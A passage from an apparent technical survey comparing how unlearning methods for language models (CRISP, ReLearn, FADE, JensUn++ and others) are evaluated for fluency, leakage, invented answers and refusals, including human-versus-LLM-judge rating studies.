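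The definition of relevance in GPT-4o's prompt favours ReLearn. The prompt describes a good answer as one that addresses the question's themes without necessarily being precise or detailed, and ReLearn trains models to give vague but relevant answers. The volunteers' standard reserved the top relevance score for comprehensive and precise responses, so the two sets of relevance scores measure different things. The fluency standards are closer, and GPT-4o's fluency ratings for these methods on KnowUnDo's forget set are nearly the same as the volunteers'.

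### CRISP's fluency and concept scores

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) separated fluency from subject matter more strictly. Its unlearning method uses sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. CRISP identifies the features most active on hazardous text and trains the model to suppress them. The aim is for the model to lose expert knowledge of viruses, for example, but still write sensibly about infection.

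To test this, they gave each model 100 sentence openings on biology and 100 on cybersecurity, such as "Antiviral medications work by blocking". The models continued each one for up to 50 tokens with greedy decoding. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, then gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2:

- Fluency covers grammar, natural phrasing and repetition. The prompt tells the judge to ignore relevance, completeness and informativeness.
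- Concept measures whether a given topic, such as infection, is present. The prompt tells the judge to ignore grammar and logic.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of five values:

overall = 5 / ( 1/(100 − U) + 1/R + 1/M + 1/(50F) + 1/(50C) )

U is the percentage of hazardous WMDP questions answered correctly, R is the accuracy on harmless questions in related subjects, and M is the accuracy on MMLU. F is the fluency score and C is the concept score. Multiplying F and C by 50 puts them on a scale from 0 to 100.

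| Subject and model | Method | U (lower is better) | Fluency | Concept | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 56.6 |
| | ELM | 41.4 | 0.25 | 1.24 | 33.9 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 0.56 | 1.58 | 52.5 |
| | CRISP | 30.9 | 0.77 | 1.58 | 60.1 |
| Biology, Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3 | 1.07 | 1.78 | 54.4 |
| | ELM | 27.8 | 0.14 | 1.20 | 22.1 |
| | RMU | 27.8 | 0.76 | 1.63 | 51.9 |
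| | CRISP | 29.7 | 0.92 | 1.63 | 56.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 41.0 | 1.27 | 1.43 | 61.3 |
| | ELM | 30.8 | 0.99 | 1.40 | 58.9 |
| | RMU | 33.7 | 0.68 | 1.23 | 52.5 |
| | CRISP | 29.4 | 1.14 | 1.49 | 61.7 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 2 2B | Original | 33.9 | 1.05 | 1.46 | 52.6 |
| | ELM | 28.9 | 0.76 | 1.36 | 43.3 |
| | RMU | 28.7 | 0.64 | 1.23 | 44.8 |
| | CRISP | 27.3 | 0.81 | 1.28 | 49.0 |

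CRISP has the highest fluency of the three unlearning methods in all four settings. The printed samples illustrate some of the low scores. After RMU, Llama continued a sentence about viral replication with text such as "is is being is in in is". After ELM, Llama wrote "blah blah blah" and then that it would talk about something else.

Even the original models averaged little more than 1 out of 2 for fluency. These models are small and were not trained as assistants, and greedy decoding makes them more likely to repeat themselves, which the judge is instructed to penalize. An unlearned model's score of 0.92 is low on this scale but close to the original's 1.07. In a separate test on Harry Potter, the original Gemma scored 0.64 and the CRISP version 0.68.

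The concept score can stay high even when the text is badly broken. After ELM, Gemma's biology texts averaged 0.14 for fluency but 1.20 for concept. A string of biological terms can score on concept without forming a sentence, so anyone relying on the concept score alone would miss much of the damage.

Fluency has much more influence here than in OpenUnlearning's ranking, because it is usually the lowest of the five values. On biology with Llama, CRISP leads RMU by 7.6 points overall. If CRISP had RMU's fluency of 0.56 and everything else stayed the same, its overall score would fall to 53.8 and the lead to 1.3 points. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how reliable the judge is.

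Some of the fluency differences are also small compared with the variation between texts. CRISP leads RMU on biology by 0.21 points with Llama and 0.16 with Gemma, and the published standard deviations imply standard errors of about 0.08 and 0.07 for these leads. But some of those standard deviations can't be correct. ELM is listed with an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.19, but whole-number ratings with that average must have a standard deviation of at least 0.35. If the published figures are actually variances, the standard errors rise to about 0.11 and 0.10, and the leads are less certain. On cybersecurity with Gemma, CRISP's lead of 0.05 over ELM is negligible either way.

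The results for ELM conflict with those of Gandikota and colleagues, who designed it to keep text fluent. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 settings for each method and chose the best based on how much the model forgot, its accuracy on related subjects and its MMLU score, but not its fluency. With another setting, ELM might have forgotten slightly less but produced much more fluent text, so its fluency score of 0.25 on biology with Llama isn't necessarily the best it can do.

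In this evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the sentence openings, rated the continuations and wrote the 20 sentences per subject that CRISP uses in training to keep its text coherent. Ashuach and colleagues did not compare the ratings with those of people or another judge, so the effect of using one model for all three tasks is unknown.

### People and a judge rating the same methods

Cong and colleagues provide a rare comparison of ratings by people and by a language model judge for several unlearning methods, including some that caused only moderate damage. Three volunteers with computer science backgrounds rated answers to 100 TOFU questions, from both the forget and retain sets, without knowing which model had written them. The volunteers used a scale from 1 to 3, while the judge used 1 to 5.

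| Method | Forget set: people (1–3) | Forget set: judge (1–5) | Retain set: people (1–3) | Retain set: judge (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.40 | 2.05 |
| NPO | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.38 | 3.80 |
| DPO | 2.40 | 2.94 | 2.55 | 3.87 |
| ReLearn | 2.86 | 3.87 | 2.43 | 4.13 |
| D2F | 2.88 | 4.93 | 2.73 | 4.76 |

The volunteers and the judge ranked the five methods in the same order on the forget set, but with different gaps between methods. The volunteers rated ReLearn and D2F almost the same, while the judge scored them more than a point apart. A three-point scale may have hidden a real difference, because a rater who finds two answers good enough must give both a 3. The judge's scores may also exaggerate a small difference.

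The largest disagreement is over NPO on the retain set, where the volunteers' average is 19 per cent of the way up their scale and the judge's is 70 per cent. The judge may not have been more lenient, because its ratings for GA and NPO are identical to those published in *ReLearn*. If Cong and colleagues copied them, the volunteers and the judge rated answers from different models. This problem doesn't affect DPO, ReLearn or D2F. On the retain set, people rated DPO above ReLearn and the judge did the opposite, though both gaps are small.

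These results can't show which automatic metric comes closest to human judgement, because some values in the same paper's perplexity and LS columns appear to be copied or wrongly calculated. An evaluator could settle the question by having people, a language model judge and each metric score the same saved answers, including many with only slight faults.

### Errors by language model judges

Studies outside unlearning suggest that language model judges are less reliable on fluency than on topic. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two people reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.6's ratings of 100 texts from steered models. They agreed with its topic ratings in 97 per cent of cases but with its fluency ratings in only 73 per cent. Because they saw the model's ratings, they may have agreed more often than if they had scored the texts independently.

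Macocco and colleagues found the same pattern, with a kappa of 0.78 for whether the intended concept was present and 0.62 for fluency. The judge was clearly more lenient than people about whether a text followed its instruction, giving the top score to 176 texts that people had given the middle score. Many of these texts answered a prompt such as "Explain a belief" with a definition of the word "belief".

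A lenient judge can still rank methods as people would if it is equally lenient towards every kind of text. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual translation, points out that a constant difference between judge and human scores leaves the ranking of models unchanged. But a judge that is lenient only towards vague answers will favour unlearning methods that produce them.

A judge's reliability can also depend on the language. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* found that judges' fluency scores varied considerably between Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian, even though the same controlled process produced the dialogues. A judge checked only on English answers may therefore be unreliable for a model unlearned in another language.

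### Cost and repeatability

Ashuach and colleagues spent about $20 on their ratings. The tests on biology and cybersecurity alone needed 3,200 scores, so each cost at most about 0.6 cents. At 20 seconds per score, a person would need almost 18 hours for the same work, and three raters per text would triple that. The difference in cost helps explain why human studies of unlearned models usually cover only a few methods and perhaps a hundred questions.

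Judge ratings are easier to repeat if the paper gives the full prompt and the exact version of the judge. Ashuach and colleagues give both, including the version date of Claude Sonnet 4. Xu and colleagues publish their prompt but name the judge only as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has released in several versions. Even a fixed judge can score the same answer differently if it samples its replies at random, and an evaluator can measure this variation by having it rate the same answers twice. Evaluators can also check ratings by using several judges. In *M-GATE*, three judges gave the same score in 59 per cent of comparisons and came within one point in 92 per cent.

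Ratings also vary because the answers differ between runs. Xu and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, whereas greedy decoding, as in the CRISP tests, gives nearly the same text each time. Retraining the model can change the ratings even more. On TOFU's forget set, ReLearn's fluency was 4.76 in the original paper but 3.87 when Cong and colleagues tested it with the same metrics. The difference could come from the training, the sampled answers or a change in the judge. If both groups had published their answers, one judge could have rated both sets and ruled out a change in the judge.

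## Fluent answers that are false or still leak

The specimens FALSE and LEAK differ by one word, "Lisbon" or "Tartu", and a good fluency metric should give them similar scores. You therefore can't tell from a high score whether the model invented a fact or disclosed the one it was supposed to forget.

Xu and colleagues published a case between a false answer and a leak. Asked for the email address of a simulated person, the NPO model replied "isabella.marquez@futuromail.es", which differs by one letter from the true address, ending in "futuramail.es". The reply is only an address, not a sentence, but it is readable and well formed. Its ROUGE-L score was 0.09, which would normally indicate good forgetting, yet they label it as not forgotten. A message sent to that address would not arrive, but anyone who noticed the odd spelling could guess the real one.

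Fluency can improve when a model starts to leak. Given the words "Sven Eriksson resides at", the GA model repeated "at" 128 times. After Xu and colleagues converted the model's weights to bfloat16, a less precise number format, it completed the sentence with "at 77 Frost Street, Stockholm", the true address. The score on any fluency metric that detects loops would improve. Across the test, the conversion lowered the forgetting rate by 9.7 per cent for GA and 18.2 per cent for NPO.

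### Generic replacements for Harry Potter

In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained Llama 2 7B to replace specific facts from the Harry Potter books with plausible alternatives, so that it would behave as if it had never seen the books. Gradient ascent seemed unsuitable because most words in a novel have nothing to do with its plot. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mainly damages the model's understanding of "my name is". Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would just make "Hermione" the most likely answer.

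They therefore needed to guess what a model without this knowledge would have predicted for each word in the books. They made these guesses in two ways and combined the results.

The first was to train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more inclined to mention their characters. A token whose raw score rises during this training is probably specific to the books, so the formula lowers its score:

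generic score = original score − α · max(0, reinforced score − original score)

Here α is a positive setting. Suppose "Ron" scores 8 in the original model and 12 in the reinforced model, while "them" scores 5 in both. With α = 1, the generic score is 4 for "Ron" and 5 for "them", so "them" becomes the preferred token.

The second was to replace the books' distinctive terms. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to help build a dictionary of about 1,500 terms with generic equivalents, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Skyball" for "Quidditch". The original model's predictions on the translated text became the training targets for the untranslated text, so the fine-tuned model learned to continue a passage about Hermione and Ron with "Jack" where the book has "Harry". This could produce inconsistent sentences, such as one in which Harry introduces himself as Jon, so they excluded later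 appearances of a replaced term from the loss.

The targets are ordinary words that fit the sentence, which helps explain why the model stayed fluent. After "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" fell from 0.22 to zero over 120 training steps, while the probability of "the" rose from 0.09 to 0.57. Accuracy on seven common benchmarks fell by at most 2.3 percentage points.

However, the model also invented facts. When asked who Harry Potter is, it replied that he "is a British actor, writer, and director", and it said his two best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Yao and colleagues objected to the first answer because they think giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one.

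Later tests of the Harry Potter model found more invented answers, but they provide examples rather than a rate. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) compares the model's answers with those of the original Llama 2. The unlearned model attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to Chris Moriarty, denied that J.K. Rowling had written the series, and denied that the series existed. These answers contradict one another, so the model had not learned a consistent replacement.

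The model also retained some of the knowledge. In *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), it answered a question in Russian by saying that Harry Potter is a fictional character from Rowling's novels. The model could therefore invent an answer or leak the real one, depending on the language of the question, and write fluently in both cases.

### FADE and the case for matching a retain model

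Whether invention is a fault depends on the standard of comparison. A retain model may also invent an answer when it lacks the fact. Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, argue that an unlearned model should make the same kinds of guesses with about the same probabilities. They propose Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence (FADE) to measure how far it is from doing so:

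FADE = E_R[ log( p_R(x) / p_U(x) ) ] + E_U[ log( p_U(x) / p_R(x) ) ]

Here p_R(x) and p_U(x) are the probabilities that the retain model and the unlearned model assign to an answer x, given the same question. The first average is over answers sampled from the retain model, and the second is over answers sampled from the unlearned model. FADE is 0 if the two models assign every answer the same probability, and it has no upper limit.

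Suppose a retain model names Tartu as Mara Velin's birthplace in 1 per cent of its answers. If the unlearned model names Tartu in 90 per cent and otherwise answers like the retain model, FADE is about 6.0. FADE would be the same if the answer that rose from 1 to 90 per cent were Lisbon or a refusal. It measures how much the unlearned model's answers differ from the retain model's, but not whether the difference comes from a leak, a fixed invention or a refusal.

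Cho and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to test five methods for unlearning 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the authors in TOFU. The methods were GA, NPO, DPO, gradient difference (GD, called GradDiff elsewhere) and inverted hinge loss (IHL). They sampled 100 answers per question. Retain models trained with different random seeds also differ from each other, so they used the FADE between two such models as the practical target.

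One question asked for the profession of an invented author's father. The retain models answered fluently with guesses such as videographer, dermatologist and massage therapist. The three retain models gave the videographer answer probabilities of about 0.30, 0.06 and 0.002, so even the target behaviour varied considerably. DPO gave that answer a probability of about 6 in 10 million, and NPO about 1 in 100 billion.

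The next table shows what the unlearned models wrote instead. The scores are negative log probabilities for whole answers, so lower means more likely. The last column is the retain model's score minus the unlearned model's. Each answer contributes this difference to the second average in FADE.

| Method | Answer | Unlearned model | Retain model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | "narratives", repeated | 100.5 | 152.0 | 51.5 |
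| GD | "and", repeated | 93.5 | 89.0 | −4.5 |
| IHL | "the", repeated | 20.4 | 89.0 | 68.6 |
| NPO | Gibberish that begins with the role of a hairdresser | 232.0 | 420.0 | 188.0 |
| DPO | A statement that the subject is outside its understanding | 9.9 | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| DPO | A sentence naming the father as a civil engineer | 12.2 | 45.8 | 33.6 |

The readable refusal increases the distance more than GA's repeated text does, and GD's repetition of "and" would reduce the distance. FADE is therefore a poor substitute for a fluency metric, although its first average heavily penalises GA and GD for assigning almost no probability to the retain model's guesses.

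DPO's "civil engineer" may well be a leak, since it appears in two of the three DPO answers that Cho and colleagues print but in none of the retain model's ten most likely answers. The low probability of DPO's answer under the retain model could also come partly from its wording, because it begins with "The father of" whereas the retain model's answers begin with the author's name.

The GA and GD values call for some caution. GA produced only the "narratives" loop in 100 trials, so the loop's probability under the model should be near 1 and its negative log probability near 0, but the reported value is 100.5.

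No method came close to the distance between two retain models. DPO and NPO often stopped improving well before reaching it, and GA and GD moved further away as unlearning continued. IHL nevertheless had nearly perfect forget quality after unlearning 10 per cent of the authors.

Cho and colleagues also found a clear leak that forget quality had partly hidden. After GA on 1 per cent of the authors, the base-10 logarithm of forget quality's p-value rose from −20.73 to −5.03, but in their examples the model still reproduced the correct answers word for word. Forget quality uses paraphrased answers, and with the original answers the value fell to −31.05. Even −5.03 is a p-value of about 0.00001, so the model would still have failed the usual threshold for successful unlearning.

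Matching a retain model is only one possible goal of unlearning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tests its method, K-FADE (unrelated to the FADE metric), on WMDP to measure the suppression of hazardous knowledge and separately on TOFU to measure similarity to a retrained model. Someone who wants to block instructions for making a weapon may have no reason to want the model to give plausible guesses instead.

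### JensUn and the case for refusals

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) consider it undesirable to replace forgotten information with hallucinations. They also object to methods such as GA that push the model away from the old answer without specifying a new one. Their method, JensUn, trains the model to reply "No idea".

JensUn uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With M as the average of distributions P and Q,

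JSD(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P, M) + ½ · KL(Q, M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. JSD cannot exceed log 2, so the forget loss has a limit, unlike GA's. It also starts gently. If the original model gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.001, the total size of the gradient on the raw scores is about 0.007, compared with about 2 for an ordinary KL loss. Singh and colleagues argue that this prevents large early changes that would harm the rest of the model.

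JensUn's training target repeats "No idea" and is cut to the length of the original answer, so the target for a six-word answer is "No idea No idea No idea". If each word is one token, the target for a twenty-word answer has a distinct-token share of 0.10. As described, the target gives the model no example of stopping after the first "No idea".

To measure forgetting, Singh and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, whether each answer was correct. They phrased each question in up to 15 ways, with and without three unrelated questions and answers before it. They counted a fact as forgotten only if the unlearned model answered every version incorrectly. On their dataset of lesser-known facts, this test raised the measured accuracy of unlearned models by up to 43 per cent, but JensUn still scored zero, the best possible result.

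This score, like other forgetting scores, counts a refusal, a false answer and a loop as forgotten, and it would probably count the near-copied email address too. Singh and colleagues measured response quality on AlpacaEval's general instructions, so this would not reveal broken answers to forget-set questions.

### From gibberish to valid refusals in JensUn++

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* when they asked models about the singer Britney Spears. The JensUn model produced "No doubt's lead singer, Gwen Stefani" and repeated it. Its answer started with the first word of "No idea" but continued with the name of the band No Doubt. The NPO model gave a short, readable claim about an invented scandal. Such a claim can harm a real person, unlike an invented profession for a fictional author, and Peleg and colleagues call such output ethically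 and legally unacceptable.

Their method, JensUn++, trains the model to say, "Unfortunately, I am unable to verify this information." They took the wording from the original Llama model's responses to questions about non-existent facts and added "Unfortunately". Three other changes are intended to make the refusals more reliable and limit side effects:

- The first token of each answer gets half the total weight in the loss, because a wrong first token can determine everything after it.
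- Some training examples begin with part of the forgotten answer, such as "Mara Velin was", and the model must switch to the refusal from there.
- The training procedure rescales the forget loss so that its gradient is about as large as the retain loss's gradient, before applying fixed weights to both.

The accompanying benchmark, SUITE, has 25 facts on each of four topics: the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Direct questions ask for a fact, reverse questions state the fact and ask which event it belongs to, and indirect questions omit the topic's name. Every question has 15 variants, and again a fact counts as forgotten only if none of them reveals it.

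The table shows results for two small models after they unlearned the four topics one after another. Forget and retain values are percentages. The last column is n-gram entropy on 500 AlpacaEval instructions, on the same scale as RWKU's fluency score.

| Model | Method | Facts still known | Gibberish on forget-set questions | Retain accuracy | N-gram entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 95 | 0.4 | 53.2 | 752 |
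| | GradDiff | 38 | 84.1 | 47.4 | 722 |
| | NPO | 29 | 25.3 | 43.3 | 600 |
| | PDU | 33 | 79.6 | 51.8 | 661 |
| | JensUn | 14 | 77.2 | 50.0 | 689 |
| | JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 51.6 | 728 |
| Ministral 3 3B | Original | 88 | 0.2 | 53.1 | 801 |
| | GradDiff | 6 | 94.1 | 39.9 | 749 |
| | NPO | 36 | 12.8 | 41.4 | 704 |
| | PDU | 15 | 58.0 | 42.2 | 663 |
| | JensUn | 4 | 73.2 | 47.9 | 642 |
| | JensUn++ | 3 | 0.0 | 50.1 | 707 |

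JensUn++ eliminated the gibberish and also left the models knowing the fewest facts. When the models unlearned all four topics at once, gibberish stayed at or below 0.1 per cent, and the models still knew between 0 and 10 per cent of the facts. Peleg and colleagues designed both the benchmark and JensUn++, and they tuned all the methods on one of the four topics, so an independent test would be useful.

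As in RWKU, the entropy score misses damage confined to forget-set answers. On Ministral, GradDiff has the highest entropy of the five methods, although 94.1 per cent of its forget-set answers are gibberish.

A low gibberish rate doesn't guarantee a good answer. NPO produced much less gibberish than GradDiff on both models, but 36 per cent of the facts were still recoverable from Ministral after NPO. Other NPO answers could be fluent but false.

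Refusals can also spread to questions that the model should still answer. JensUn++ lowered accuracy on the retain questions closest to the forgotten topics from 44.0 to 38.7 per cent with Llama and from 38.7 to 29.3 per cent with Ministral. An unnecessary refusal is as readable as a necessary one, so evaluators can find this loss only by checking correctness.

Cho and colleagues would judge JensUn++'s refusals very differently, because they count a refusal as a failure if a retain model would be unlikely to give it. They also argue that such behaviour can reveal that someone removed information. In their example, image-generation models that had unlearned Van Gogh's style produced images without any distinctive style only when the prompt named him. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) is more permissive and counts even theatrical ignorance as correct. When asked about Hermione's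 time-travel device, one model "blinks innocently" and says it has never heard of such a thing.

### Checks that distinguish these answers

Four kinds of check can supply information that a fluency score lacks, but each needs something extra.

| Check | What it needs besides the answer | What it can distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Entities and entailment | The true answer and models to extract and compare facts | LEAK from FALSE |
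| Relevance rating | The question and a judge | Answers on the subject from loops and unrelated text |
| Refusal detection | A list of phrases or a judge | REFUSAL from the other specimens |
| FADE | A retain model, probabilities from both models and many sampled answers | Typical behaviour from unusual behaviour |

An entailment model predicts whether one text (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Swapping the two texts can change the result. LEAK implies "Mara Velin was born in Tartu", but that sentence does not imply LEAK, because it doesn't mention a bakery. To test forgetting, Xu and colleagues therefore use the model's output as the premise and the true answer as the hypothesis. FALSE contradicts the true answer, and REFUSAL neither implies nor contradicts it.

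Their forgetting rate combines this test with a count of key entities. A language model extracts the entities, and a second model compares their meanings, so small differences in form don't matter. The near-copied email address would probably count as a match. But the rule also counts any contradiction as forgetting, so the address could still pass if the entailment model treated the changed letter as a contradiction. Because the coverage threshold is 30 per cent, an answer that reveals one of the four entities in a true answer, or 25 per cent, also counts as forgotten.

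Relevance ratings can't replace a fact check of this kind, because LEAK is perfectly relevant.

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) detects refusals by searching for fixed phrases in answers to 1,200 WMDP questions, asked with and without an instruction to refuse when unsure. The search covers expressions such as "I don't know", single words such as "sorry" and "unclear", and "No" at the start of a sentence. If that last pattern accepts any sentence that begins with "No", JensUn's loop about No Doubt's lead singer would count as a refusal. The study also used GPT-4.1 mini to check the phrase search on 4,000 responses from four unlearning methods, and a judge like this could catch such mistakes.
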